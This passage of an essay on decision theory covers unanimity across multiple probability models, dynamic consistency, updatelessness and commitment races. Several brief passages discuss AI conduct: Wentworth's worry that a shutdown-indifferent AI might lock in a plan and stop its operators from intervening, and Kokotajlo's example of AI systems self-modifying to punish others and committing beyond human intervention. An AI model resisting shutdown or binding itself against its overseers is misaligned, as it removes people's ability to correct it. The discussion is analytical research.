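Lukas also argued that avoiding dominated plans is more demanding than it first appears. To avoid sure losses, an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some precise set of beliefs, and Lukas found it natural to require that those beliefs lie within the agent's own set of models. Many ordinary ways of living might fail this requirement. For example, someone might change their work completely after learning how shrimp are slaughtered but change nothing after learning seemingly important facts about the distant future. It is hard to think of reasonable beliefs that would make this the best policy for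 total welfare.

A respondent rejected the requirement, arguing that the precise beliefs are a mathematical device for describing a pattern of behaviour and that the agent needn't find them reasonable. Clifton and DiGiovanni similarly say in the post itself that the prior that would justify someone's decisions after the fact may be unrelated to what that person believes.

Suppose an agent facing Elga's bets has only two models in its set, one giving H a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.8. Accepting both bets is the best policy for someone who gives H a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but neither model's probability is in that range. Accepting only A is better under the first model, and accepting only B is better under the second. Does an agent that takes both bets therefore believe, in some sense, that H has a probability of around 0.5?

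One participant in the thread argued that the beliefs that rationalise a policy must lie within the agent's set of reasonable beliefs. There is always some chance that someone will ask the agent to bet on H directly. On this argument, the agent would have to bet at the odds that rationalise its policy to keep the whole policy consistent, and it may only bet at odds within its set. The respondent replied that the agent may bet at odds outside its set if the set has gaps. For example, an agent might regard probabilities from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7 as reasonable, but not 0.5. It could still bet as if the probability were 0.5, because no alternative does better under every model. So the rationalising beliefs have to lie within the set only if the set is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. The respondent knew of no argument that the set should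 be convex.

This reply seems sufficient for ex ante unanimity. The rule requires a policy to beat the default under each model, and accepting both of Elga's bets does so, whether or not it is the best policy under any model.

Convexity also matters in an example from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). It considers a proposition so obscure that its probability could be below 0.01 or above 0.99. You can choose a gamble that saves 100 lives if the proposition is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an option that saves one life for sure. Neither gamble dominates the sure option, because each saves fewer than one life in expectation at one end of the range. But the sure option is not best under any model.

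Thornley then adds a fair coin. Betting on the proposition if the coin lands heads and against it if it lands tails saves 50 lives in expectation, whatever the proposition's probability. So if the default is saving one life, every model endorses tossing the coin, even though they don't all endorse either gamble alone. More generally, with finitely many actions and a closed, convex set of models, if an action isn't best under any model, some randomised alternative beats it under every model.

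This result can fail without convexity. If the only models are the two at 0.1 and 0.8, no randomised choice dominates accepting both of Elga's bets. For instance, a fair coin toss between A alone and B alone is worth only $2.50.

Thornley concludes that an agent should choose an action that is uniquely best under at least one model. Clifton, one of three judges of an essay competition that Thornley won, liked the argument but thought that being best under one model was very weak support for an action, since it may look terrible under the others. He was also reluctant to say that an agent must prefer the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, the agent will no longer prefer the resulting gamble to the sure option. He called this an unfortunate feature of the unanimity rule and said he had no fix for it. Thornley replied that a mixture can sometimes be better than either of its parts,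 as when a coin toss is the fairest way to decide which of two people gets a benefit.

### One extreme model

An agent that requires unanimity has to decide which models to include, and adding one more can change its decision. Suppose its default is to refuse Omega, and its probabilities for No-mega run from 0.1 to 0.33. Paying is worth more than refusing under every model, though only by about $17 at 0.33, so the agent pays. If the range extends to 0.34, the agent refuses, because paying is worth $133 less than refusing at 0.34, even though it is worth $3,455 more at 0.1.

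Magnus Vinding thinks requiring unanimity gives too much power to a single model. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) gives the example of an action that might prevent a group of beings from being tortured for life. Its expected effect ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. If unanimity is the only test, neither this action nor doing nothing counts as better. If a tiny piece of evidence then removes the nanosecond from the range, the action becomes strictly better. Vinding finds it implausible that such weak evidence should settle the choice when all the earlier evidence had no effect on it.

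An agent with a single prior also has a threshold, switching from paying to refusing when the probability of No-mega passes about 0.331. But at that point it considers the two policies almost equally good, so a small error in the probability barely lowers its expected payoff. An agent that requires unanimity can switch while the policies' expected payoffs still differ greatly under most of its models.

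The edges of the set may also be vague. DiGiovanni accepts that someone who writes down a range starting at 0.45 may be unable to say whether 0.42 should be excluded. He thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily. This seems a reasonable defence of using a set, but it is a weaker defence of giving a veto to a model whose membership is unclear.

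Another critic in the 2026 debate proposed trimming the set of models, so that one option is better than another if it does better under every model except those in a small margin at the boundary. The critic admitted that nobody can say exactly how much to trim, but argued that trimming nothing is also a substantive choice, because it gives the least plausible models as much power as the most plausible ones. A reader then asked for an example of an action that the trimmed rule would recommend.

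When the range ends at 0.34, trimming it would leave only models that endorse paying Omega. Trimming would help much less with Elga's bet A, because the agent would have to discard every model from 0.6 to 0.8, more than a quarter of the range, before all the rest endorsed the bet. Trimming also only moves the boundary, so a single model just inside the new one can still block a policy.

Vinding would replace the yes-or-no test with degrees. One of his illustrative formulas takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, then divides the difference between the midpoints by half the sum of the ranges' widths. When neither option dominates the other, a score near 1 means that the first is much better supported. With probabilities from 0.1 to 0.34, paying Omega scores about 0.93 against refusing. Vinding thinks there may be better formulas.

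Midpoints have problems too. In 2010, Elga considered a simpler midpoint rule, on which someone whose probability for an event ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 must pay exactly $45 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the event happens. He questioned how evidence too thin to justify an exact probability could justify an exact price.

Clifton objects that the comparison can reverse when the same background consequences are added to both options. Vinding gives an example with four models. Option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, while B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 for A and −1 for B, so A is ahead. Adding something worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both changes the midpoints to −1 for A and 0 for B. B is now ahead, although the difference between the options under each model hasn't changed. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable if what matters is the range of total outcomes. Unanimity doesn't have this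 problem, because it compares the options one model at a time and anything common to both cancels out.

A commenter on Vinding's essay questioned whether any model in the set can count as an outlier. The commenter argued that if one model were less plausible than another, the agent would have left it out. The agent cannot rank the models that remain, so a model that disagrees with the rest is no less credible than they are. Vinding replied that if people can tell plausible models from implausible ones, it would be surprising if they could make no finer distinctions. He seems to be right about many real sets of models. But an agent that can make finer distinctions knows more than which models are in the set, and it needs to explain why it doesn't use that information to weight them.

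The judges took the objections seriously but were not persuaded. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Andreas Mogensen saw the unanimity rule as answering a categorical question, whether one option should be preferred to another, and was unsure what a graded answer would mean. Clifton suspected that in practice the set's boundaries are so vague that even the degrees would be indeterminate.

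How vulnerable a policy is to a veto depends on what the added models disagree about. Accepting both of Elga's bets earns $5 whether or not H is true, so it is a gain under every model even if their probabilities for H range from 0 to 1. But if the agent adds a model in which the bookmaker has a one-in-three chance of not paying out winnings, the expected gain under that model is zero, and the agent goes back to declining both bets.

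## Does either agent want to abandon its policy after learning something?

An updateless agent never wants to abandon its policy, because nothing it learns changes how it ranks policies. Ex ante unanimity is a rule for choosing a policy at time zero, and it doesn't settle whether the agent will later want to abandon that policy. If the agent updates each of its models and consults them again before every step, it might find that the best next step differs between models, or even that some other step is better than the policy's under all of them.

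Economists call a way of choosing dynamically consistent if an agent that plans how to respond to a piece of information has no reason to depart from the plan when that information arrives. With several models, a way of choosing can fail this condition in two ways, which create different problems for the agent.

### A laboratory with two virologists

Ekholm and Baker (2021), in *Multiple Beliefs, Dominance and Dynamic Consistency*, imagine a laboratory that has two months to develop a vaccine during an epidemic. Either strain A or strain B of a virus is causing the epidemic, and the laboratory will learn which after one month. It can work on only one of three candidate vaccines (alpha, beta and gamma) at a time, but it can switch after the first month. A policy specifies which vaccine to research in the first month, which to research in the second if the strain is A, and which to research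 in the second if it is B, so there are 27 possible policies.

The laboratory's two leading virologists disagree. The first gives strain A a probability of 90 percent, and the second gives it 10 percent. They also disagree about how likely each vaccine is to work against each strain after one or two months of research. The manager wants as many effective vaccines as possible on average, and treats each virologist's opinions as a model. Only seven of the 27 policies are undominated. Their values follow from the virologists' probabilities:

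| First month | Next, if strain A | Next, if strain B | Effective vaccines expected by virologist 1 | Effective vaccines expected by virologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | alpha | gamma | 0.815 | 0.26 |
| alpha | alpha | beta | 0.805 | 0.53 |
| beta | alpha | beta | 0.80 | 0.635 |
| beta | alpha | gamma | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| gamma | alpha | beta | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| gamma | alpha | gamma | 0.695 | 0.78 |
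| gamma | gamma | gamma | 0.335 | 0.80 |

Suppose the manager picks the policy with the best worst case, which is to work on gamma first, then switch to alpha if the strain is A or stay with gamma if it is B. This policy is expected to produce at least 0.695 effective vaccines. The laboratory spends a month on gamma and learns that the strain is B. A second month on gamma is now worth 0.65 according to the first virologist and 0.80 according to the second, while switching to beta is worth 0.70 according to both. Under the same worst-case rule, the manager must now abandon the plan and switch to beta. Ekholm and Baker call this fallacious inconsistency, meaning that an action is part of a policy that was acceptable at the start, but the action itself is unacceptable when the time comes to take it.

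Now suppose the manager only rules out dominated policies and picks one of the seven that starts with beta. The strain turns out to be A. Switching to alpha, as planned, is still acceptable, but a second month on beta has become acceptable too, because the second virologist rates it slightly higher than alpha, at 0.55 against 0.50. At time zero, every policy that continued with beta after strain A was dominated. The one the second virologist rated highest was worth 0.43 and 0.685, while starting with gamma could yield 0.695 and 0.78. After a month on beta, the laboratory can no longer start with gamma, so continuing with beta is no longer dominated. Ekholm and Baker call this fallible inconsistency, meaning that the agent can still carry out its plan but may also do something it had ruled out.

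Elga's two bets have the same structure. It is acceptable to turn down bet A while planning to accept bet B. When B is offered, accepting it is better under some models and worse under others, so declining it is acceptable too, even though declining both bets is worse than accepting both under every model.

Ekholm and Baker also apply their method to emissions targets for 2030 and 2070, using four combinations of beliefs about how sensitive the climate is and how much damage warming does. If the 2030 target is 32 gigatonnes, the undominated plans allow roughly 9 to 11 gigatonnes in 2070 after one of the four possible sets of findings. Once those findings arrive, anything from 8 to 15 gigatonnes is undominated. The plans that had dominated "32, then 15" all had higher emissions in 2030 and lower emissions in 2070, so it is now too late to follow them. The newly acceptable options tend to work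 against the first decision. For example, an agent that set a strict target in 2030 may be free to choose a lax one in 2070.

An agent with a complete ranking of its options cannot have one kind of inconsistency without the other. Ekholm and Baker think this is why earlier writers had not separated them. If a rejected action rises to the top of a complete ranking, the planned action must have lost its place or be tied. When models disagree, the two actions can be unranked relative to each other.

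### Paying for commitment

According to Ekholm and Baker, an agent that foresees fallacious inconsistency would always pay some small amount in advance to commit itself, because otherwise it will drop the plan it now considers best. An agent that foresees only fallible inconsistency would pay nothing, because it needs no incentive to continue with a plan that remains acceptable.

The second claim holds only if the agent can count on itself to keep following its policy. Suppose Elga's bettor expects to turn down both bets, since each refusal will be permissible when it comes. A device that costs $1 and forces the bettor to accept both would leave a sure $4 instead of nothing, so buying it is better under every model. If the bettor instead expects to accept A and then decline B, the device is worth buying under some models but not others, because holding A alone is worth $12.50 under one model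 and −$5 under another.

Ekholm and Baker come close to this point in their conclusion, where they suggest that a single prior may be better when commitment is a serious difficulty, for example when one person makes the early decisions and someone else makes the later ones. A successor who is free to choose any acceptable option has no particular reason to choose the one the first person had in mind.

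### Why an undominated plan stays acceptable

Ekholm and Baker prove that an agent that rules out only dominated options never suffers fallacious inconsistency. The proof is short. As in the umbrella example, a policy's value under model m is a sum with one term for each observation y:

EUₘ(π) = Σᵧ Pₘ(y) × EUₘ(π(y) | y)

Here π(y) is the action that the policy prescribes after y. Suppose that it prescribes a, but that after y arrives, some other action b is better under every model that had considered y possible. Let π′ be the policy that prescribes b after y and otherwise matches π. The terms for all other observations are the same in both sums, so they cancel:

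EUₘ(π′) − EUₘ(π) = Pₘ(y) × [EUₘ(b | y) − EUₘ(a | y)]

The difference is positive under every model that gave y a positive probability and zero under every other model, so π′ already dominated π at time zero. An undominated policy therefore never prescribes an action that turns out to be dominated.

In the laboratory, for example, a policy might start with beta and move to gamma if the strain is A. On learning that it is A, both virologists would rather move to alpha, from which the first expects 0.5 more vaccines and the second 0.2 more. Multiplying these gains by each virologist's initial probability for strain A shows that replacing gamma with alpha would have improved the policy from the start, by 0.45 vaccines in the first's estimate and 0.02 in the second's.

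The theorem concerns undominated policies, whereas ex ante unanimity only requires a policy to beat the default. Someone whose default is never to carry an umbrella would endorse always carrying one, since that is worth 6 instead of 5. They would then want to leave it at home after hearing a "dry" forecast, which they could have foreseen because following the forecast was worth 7. An agent using ex ante unanimity can avoid such reversals by choosing an undominated policy from those that meet its requirement.

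Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the models will never unanimously reject the next step of the plan. They may not unanimously support it either. After Elga's bettor accepts bet A, the models disagree about adding B. If the bettor's default is still to decline whatever the models disagree about, the plan fails halfway. If the plan itself has become the default, as Bewley's inertia assumption suggests it should, the bettor accepts B and collects $5. So the agent has to treat an adopted policy as its new default, which the definition of ex ante unanimity doesn't require.

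### Consistency depends on keeping every model

The proof also assumes that the agent updates all of its models. Bastianello and colleagues report that Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proved an equivalence for Bewley's rule. An agent updates every model by Bayes' rule if and only if it is dynamically consistent and ignores what its options would have yielded in states it has ruled out. An updateless agent violates the second condition when it pays Omega for the sake of the heads branch.

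Keeping every model can be hard to defend when some have predicted badly. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) describes Kate, who consults three experts on whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. The first expert had given only a 5 in 12 chance of no growth, while the second had given 10 in 12 and the third 11 in 12. If Kate updates all three models, the first expert keeps as much influence as the others. Another established method keeps only the models that gave the evidence the highest probability, which leaves just the third expert. Kovach proposes a threshold between these extremes. For example, if Kate keeps the models that gave the evidence at least half the highest probability, she drops only the first expert.

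Dropping models can bring back fallacious inconsistency. Suppose that, if growth is ruled out, Kate can win $10 by correctly betting on whether the economy will stay constant or shrink. She plans to bet on "constant", which is undominated because the first two experts both give it a probability of 0.8 if there is no growth. But if she then listens only to the third expert, who puts it at about 0.36, she will want to bet on "shrink", and the first two can no longer veto the change.

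An agent with a single prior can learn from the experts' track records without this problem. It gives each expert some weight in advance, and updating shifts weight away from those who predicted badly. An agent with an unweighted set of experts can't adjust gradually in this way, so it must either keep poor predictors or risk a reversal.

A worst-case rule for settling disagreements can also cause reversals, as it did in the laboratory. Bastianello and colleagues discuss experts who agree that low climate sensitivity has a probability of one third but disagree about how to divide the rest between medium and high. Suppose their probabilities for medium range from 1/6 to 1/2. One policy yields 60 units of benefit if sensitivity is low or high, and another yields 60 if it is medium or high. Every expert values the second at 40, but the first may be worth as little as 30, so the worst-case rule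 selects the second. If research then rules out high sensitivity, the worst case is 24 for the first policy and 20 for the second, so the rule now selects the first. The experts would not unanimously favor either policy before or after the research.

Bastianello and colleagues restore consistency by adding experts. The enlarged group includes everyone who combines one original expert's probabilities for what the research will find with another's opinions about what would follow. With these figures, the worst case before the research becomes 30 for the first policy and about 26.7 for the second, so the rule selects the first policy both before and after the research. The agent therefore avoids regret, but the enlarged group no longer agrees, as the original experts did, that low sensitivity has a probability of one third or that the second policy is worth 40. Every original expert preferred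 that policy to a sure benefit of 35, but some of the added experts prefer the sure benefit.

### When one branch depends on another

In the proof, replacing a with b changes only one term of the sum. This is because Ekholm and Baker assume that the agent's policy doesn't affect the probabilities of what it will observe, and that the payoff after an observation depends only on what the agent has actually done. For example, a vaccine's chance of working against strain A doesn't depend on what the laboratory would have researched if the strain had been B.

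Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption. Suppose an agent trusts Omega's predictions but isn't sure that Omega is honest. Let r now be the probability that Omega would really hand over the $10,000 on heads to someone who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, paying is worth half of $10,000 × r minus half of $100:

EUᵣ(pay) = 5,000r − 50

Refusing is worth nothing. Each value of r gives a different model:

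| Model | Paying, judged before the toss | Paying, once the agent sees tails |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | −$50 | −$100 |
| r = 0.05 | $200 | −$100 |
| r = 0.9 | $4,450 | −$100 |

If the agent's models range from r = 0.05 to r = 0.9, then under every model paying is the better policy in advance, but refusing is better by $100 once Omega asks for the money. This is fallacious inconsistency, and it arises even though the agent has kept all its models and uses no worst-case rule.

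The proof fails because its formula compares the policies of paying and refusing only in the tails branch, the one branch where they prescribe different actions. The formula therefore implies that refusing is better at time zero by half of $100, or $50. But switching to refusal also loses the agent a prize in the heads branch, worth $5,000 × r at time zero. For r = 0.05 that is a loss of $250, so refusing is worse overall by $200.

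The proof fails for a different reason in Parfit's hitchhiker. It multiplies both actions' values by the same probability of reaching the point of decision, but a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay is less likely to get there. Suppose the driver's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.99. In the desert, a policy of paying is worth at least $59,400 and a policy of refusing at most $40,000, so paying is better under every model, but once the hitchhiker is in the city, keeping the $1,000 is better under all of them.

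Neither reversal depends on disagreement among models. Before the toss, an agent with a single value of r above 0.01 would also endorse paying, and afterwards it would refuse if it updated. Elga's problem arises because the later models disagree with each other, so an agent with one prior would not face it. An agent with many models can face both problems. Making the adopted policy its new default solves Elga's problem but not Omega's, because the agent abandons even a default when every model prefers something else.

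Such an agent would pay to commit itself. If it expects to refuse on tails and can bind itself before Omega makes its prediction, spending any sum below $200 to do so is worthwhile under every model with r of at least 0.05. An updateless agent wouldn't spend anything, because it will pay Omega anyway. The agent with many models can also save the money if, after seeing tails, it still applies its unanimity test as of time zero. It then ignores the fact that refusing is now better under every model, just as the single-prior agent ignores its updated probabilities.

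The two agents differ more when the set includes a model on which Omega never pays. If r ranges from 0 to 0.9, the expected value of paying ranges from −$50 to $4,450, depending on the model. If the default is to refuse, the agent with many models keeps that policy and has nothing to regret on tails. An updateless agent that gave r an average value of 0.45 would expect to gain $2,200 from paying, so it would hand over the $100. If the default is to pay, the agent with many models keeps paying, because refusing isn't better under every model. It is then tempted to refuse on tails, as before, even though paying wasn't better under every model either.

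### Screening the options twice

A natural remedy for fallible inconsistency is to remember what one has ruled out. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a rule of this kind in response to a dispute about AI systems that people can switch off. Elliott Thornley had proposed designing an AI with no preference between certain outcomes that differ in when it shuts down, so that it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that these gaps in its preferences would lead the AI to choose dominated strategies.

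A traveller who can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo might swap a Rome ticket for an Oslo ticket, then pay $100 to swap back. Neither swap goes against the traveller's preferences, but the traveller ends up with the original ticket and $100 less. Petersen distinguishes agents whose preferences force them into such losses from agents whose preferences only permit them, and he wants a rule that excludes both.

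His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, screens plans in two steps:

1. Keep the plans that are acceptable now. This means removing any plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any that is exactly as good as one already removed.
2. From those that remain, remove any plan that was worse than an acceptable alternative at an earlier point.

The traveller may swap Rome for Oslo but may not then pay to swap back, because the original ticket was better than the same ticket with a fee. In the laboratory, the manager who started with beta and discovered strain A must move to alpha, because continuing with beta passes the first step but fails the second.

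DiGiovanni describes a similar order of steps for an agent with imprecise probabilities. The agent first rules out any action or plan that is worse than some alternative under every distribution it currently holds. From what remains, it then rules out the options that were dominated from its prior perspective. DiGiovanni adds that the second step is necessary only for someone who cares about norms that link choices at different times, and nobody is required to do what they currently judge to be worse.

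The two steps protect Elga's bettor from ending up with nothing. If the bettor has declined A, declining B passes the first step because the models disagree about it, but fails the second because declining both was worse than accepting both under every model at time zero. So the bettor must accept B. A bettor who has accepted A may still decline B, since accepting only A was undominated at time zero. Ex ante unanimity with inertia is stricter here, because the bettor adopts "accept both" and must then carry it out.

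Once Omega's coin has landed tails, paying is worse than refusing under every model, so the first step removes paying and the agent refuses. If every model had endorsed paying at time zero, the second step would seem to remove refusing as well, because refusing was dominated then. Taken literally, the two steps would leave the agent with no permitted option. DiGiovanni's remark about current lights suggests that the first step should take priority, in which case the agent keeps its $100.

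### What the consistency results assume

Petersen proves that an agent following his rule is dynamically consistent when the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, whose chance of reaching the city depends on what they would do there. He also assumes that the agent's preferences are stable as it moves through the decision, and that the agent values a plan by weighing what it prescribes in each contingency. That way of valuing plans appears to exclude counterfactual mugging, where the payoff on heads depends on what the plan prescribes on tails.

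He then drops the first assumption by turning to sophisticated choice, in which the agent reasons backwards and discards any plan it would abandon. A discarded plan can't make the alternatives look dominated. In counterfactual mugging, this agent is consistent and always has an action available, but it forgoes a policy worth between $200 and $4,450. The same reasoning leaves the hitchhiker in the desert. So consistency in these cases doesn't show that the agent followed the policy its models would have endorsed at time zero.

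Petersen also works with precise beliefs, although the representation theorem he starts from allows imprecise ones. His agent has one probability for each event but can't rank some of the outcomes. The agents in Elga's and Ekholm and Baker's examples can rank every outcome but have several probabilities for each event. The two-step rule can be stated for both kinds of agent, and Clifton and DiGiovanni apply it to imprecise probabilities, but Petersen's proofs don't automatically cover imprecise probabilities.

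Petersen treats resolute choice only briefly. Almost by definition, a resolute agent never carries out a plan that was suboptimal from its earlier perspective, and he omits the formal derivations. He remarks that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of this principle under the name "updatelessness". The comparison fits an agent with many models that pays Omega because every model endorsed paying before the coin toss.

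### Does following a plan remove the disagreement?

In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent, as he read it, somehow picks one of several acceptable plans at time zero and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. He thought this would defeat the purpose of the shutdown proposal, because an AI might pick a plan on which nobody presses the button and then actively stop its operators from changing that.

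Petersen's post distinguishes what an agent may do from what it happens to do. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that the mule preferred hay or would choose it next time.

This answer seems right about what the mule prefers, but Wentworth was concerned with what the agent does after it has chosen. An agent that resolutely follows an endorsed policy can be just as unwilling to reconsider as an updateless agent with one prior, even if it began with several models.

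### How much of the plan does the agent need?

Binding plans would be less of a burden if the agent could leave most of the details until later. Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, found that detailed contingent planning may be unnecessary. He called a programme of choices maximal if the agent prefers no other programme to it. In certain circumstances, an agent can achieve a maximal programme by making a finite calculation in each period. The calculation ignores states of the world in the distant future and could also ignore unlikely contingencies. An agent that chose this way would behave much like a satisficer, which settles for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

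This is encouraging for an agent with many models, since a complete policy for even ten binary observations contains 1,024 entries. But being maximal is a fairly weak requirement. Accepting only one of Elga's bets is maximal, and so is each of the laboratory's seven policies, including the one that the first virologist expects to produce 0.335 effective vaccines, compared with 0.815 for another policy. An agent that needs all its models to endorse its policy over a default may have to plan in more detail. For example, Lukas's advice policy beats silence only because it specifies in advance how the advice will depend on each research result.

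Ignoring unlikely contingencies is also riskier when others can predict what the agent will do. If the agent makes no plan for blackmail because a threat is improbable, but would give in if threatened, a blackmailer who can predict this has a reason to threaten it.

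## Do both agents commit before they know enough?

An agent with gaps in its plan invites blackmail, but one that commits to a complete plan early may be stuck with a plan it would have rejected after a little more thought. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how competition can push agents into committing early. Its main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash.

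Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their current options. They give in to credible threats and threaten anyone likely to give in, so Kokotajlo calls them cowards and bullies. They would all be better off if they learned about each other before committing, but each one gains by committing while the others can still adjust.

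The worst outcomes occur when two agents commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division, but they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and neither can back down.

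Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the others when it chooses, not necessarily on when it chooses. It can learn a good deal just by thinking about what they will do. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents in a race have a reason to do it as soon as possible. He is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

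*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists commitment races among the dangers of AI agents that can bind themselves. Some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them over to AI. One of its examples of a mistaken commitment is Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which has been partly blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

### The cost of responding to information

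The researcher Martín Soto sees a trade-off behind the race. An agent whose action depends on certain information can respond well to what it learns, but anyone who can influence that information or predict the response gains some control over the agent. In Chicken, a driver can avoid every crash by watching the other car and daring only if it swerves, but an opponent who knows this will dare and force the driver to swerve.

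The agent has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on what it learns, when it knows least about whether that dependence is safe. Soto argues that the agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that later decision would also depend on the information, and an opponent could exploit it in the same way.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because the difficulty is in writing the plan. Soto doubts that any rule could determine, for every prior, which information is safe to act on. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt incompatible plans, even if each plan looks best to the agent that adopts it.

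An agent with many models has to make the same decision at time zero, and its models can give conflicting answers about whether responding is safe.

### Chicken against two types of predictor

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, gives a version of Chicken that is simple enough to calculate. Alice plays against a predictor and sees his move before making her own. The "normal" type predicts her policy perfectly and does whatever is best for him given that policy. The "crazy" type dares regardless of her policy. Crazy predictors needn't be irrational, since they might just have unusual preferences. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* pointed out that a normal predictor who had committed first would look exactly like a crazy one.

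If the predictor swerves, Alice does best to dare, so we only need to compare her policies by what she does when he dares. Her payoff is −10 for a crash, −1 for swerving when he dares, and 0 for daring when he swerves. Let p be the probability that the predictor is crazy. As in the original example, Alice is aware of both types of predictor from the start. The original then turns to a case in which she has never thought of the crazy type.

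| Alice's policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice would dare back, and dares if he foresees that she would swerve. Always daring is therefore better than swerving when p is below 0.1, and worse when p is above 0.1.

An updateless Alice with p = 0.05 always dares, because she expects to lose 0.5 by daring and 1 by swerving. We can extend the example by giving Alice a set of models in which p ranges from 0.02 to 0.3. If she always dares, she then expects to lose 0.2 under the most optimistic model and 3 under the most pessimistic. Neither policy is better under every model, so she follows her default.

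| Agent | Policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless, p = 0.05 | Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Updateless, p = 0.16 | Swerve if dared | −1 | −1 |
| Many models, swerving default | Swerve if dared | −1 | −1 |
| Many models, daring default | Always dare | 0 | −10 |

An updateless agent that reduced Alice's range to its midpoint, 0.16, would swerve, while one whose prior happened to be 0.05 would dare. With many models, the choice similarly depends on the default. An agent that swerves by default yields to normal predictors who would have backed down, while one that dares by default crashes into crazy ones.

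Suppose Alice's policy is always to dare, and she sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she now knows that he is crazy and that she will lose 10 if she dares but only 1 if she swerves. If she is updateless, she still dares, because her policy was best at time zero. If she has many models and still judges policies from time zero, a default of daring makes her dare too, even though swerving is now better by 9 under every model.

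She could avoid this crash by consulting her models again after the dare. But a normal predictor would foresee that and dare, so she would lose 1 against both types, as she would if her default were to swerve.

### What the default decides

With a swerving default, the unanimity requirement prevents hasty commitment. Alice switches to daring only when p is below 0.1 in every model, for example after evidence has narrowed her range to between 0.02 and 0.08. The less she knows, the wider her range is likely to be and the harder it is for her to commit. An updateless agent has no such safeguard, because it needs an exact prior however little evidence it has. A prior of 0.05 leads to the same policy whether it comes from years of study or from a guess.

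An updateless agent with little evidence isn't necessarily reckless, however. If it gave the two types equal probability, it would swerve. But if only 2 percent of predictors are in fact crazy, Alice does worse by swerving. She loses 1 per game, whereas she would have lost an average of 0.2 by daring.

If daring is the default, the same requirement makes it harder for Alice to abandon that dangerous policy when she knows little. She will give it up only if p is above 0.1 in every model, so a single model with p at 0.02 can keep her on a collision course even if p is 0.3 in all the others.

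Chicken has no risk-free default to follow until the models agree. A driver who leaves the steering wheel alone is playing Dare, and one who swerves gives the opponent what he wanted. The predictor responds to what Alice would do, whether she chose her policy or just never found a reason to leave it.

Bewley's inertia assumption makes the agent's existing plan the default, and that plan might come from habit or from an AI's designers. The agent needs this default before it can apply the unanimity rule across its models, and the rule doesn't determine what the default is. An updateless agent's early judgement is in its prior, while some of a many-model agent's early judgement is in the default, where it may be harder to notice.

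Unanimity also doesn't protect against an error that all the models share. Suppose Alice's models put p between 0.02 and 0.08, and that range is right, but they all use a figure of 10 for her loss in a crash, taken from the same mistaken source, when the true loss is 100. By her figures, always daring loses at most 0.8 on average, so it beats swerving in every model. With the true figure, it would lose between 2 and 8. An updateless agent with the same belief about crashes would make the same mistake.

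A larger set could help if it included models with different estimates of how bad a crash would be, because one of them might block the change. But this would help only when the default was the safer policy. If Alice's default was to dare, she would keep daring even after adding a model with the correct estimate, as long as daring ranked higher under one of the old models.

### Would sensible agents race at all?

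Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two people can share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing otherwise. If the other person insists on $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. That person then expects slightly less than the $5 they would get from an even split. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help them, because his response would be the same.

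To try this in Chicken, suppose the normal predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, and he can foresee how likely she is to dare but not the outcome of her randomising. If she dares back one time in five, he loses 2 on average by daring and only 1 by swerving, so he swerves. Against a crazy predictor, she loses 2.8 on average, from one crash and four swerves in every five games. The policy is therefore worth −2.8p, which is about −0.06 under her most optimistic model and −0.84 under her most pessimistic.

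The randomised policy beats always daring under every model, and it also beats swerving, which is worth −1. So all of Alice's models endorse it with either default. The deadlock existed only because she had been choosing between always daring and always swerving. An updateless Alice with p = 0.05 would also prefer the randomised policy, since she loses 0.14 on average instead of 0.5.

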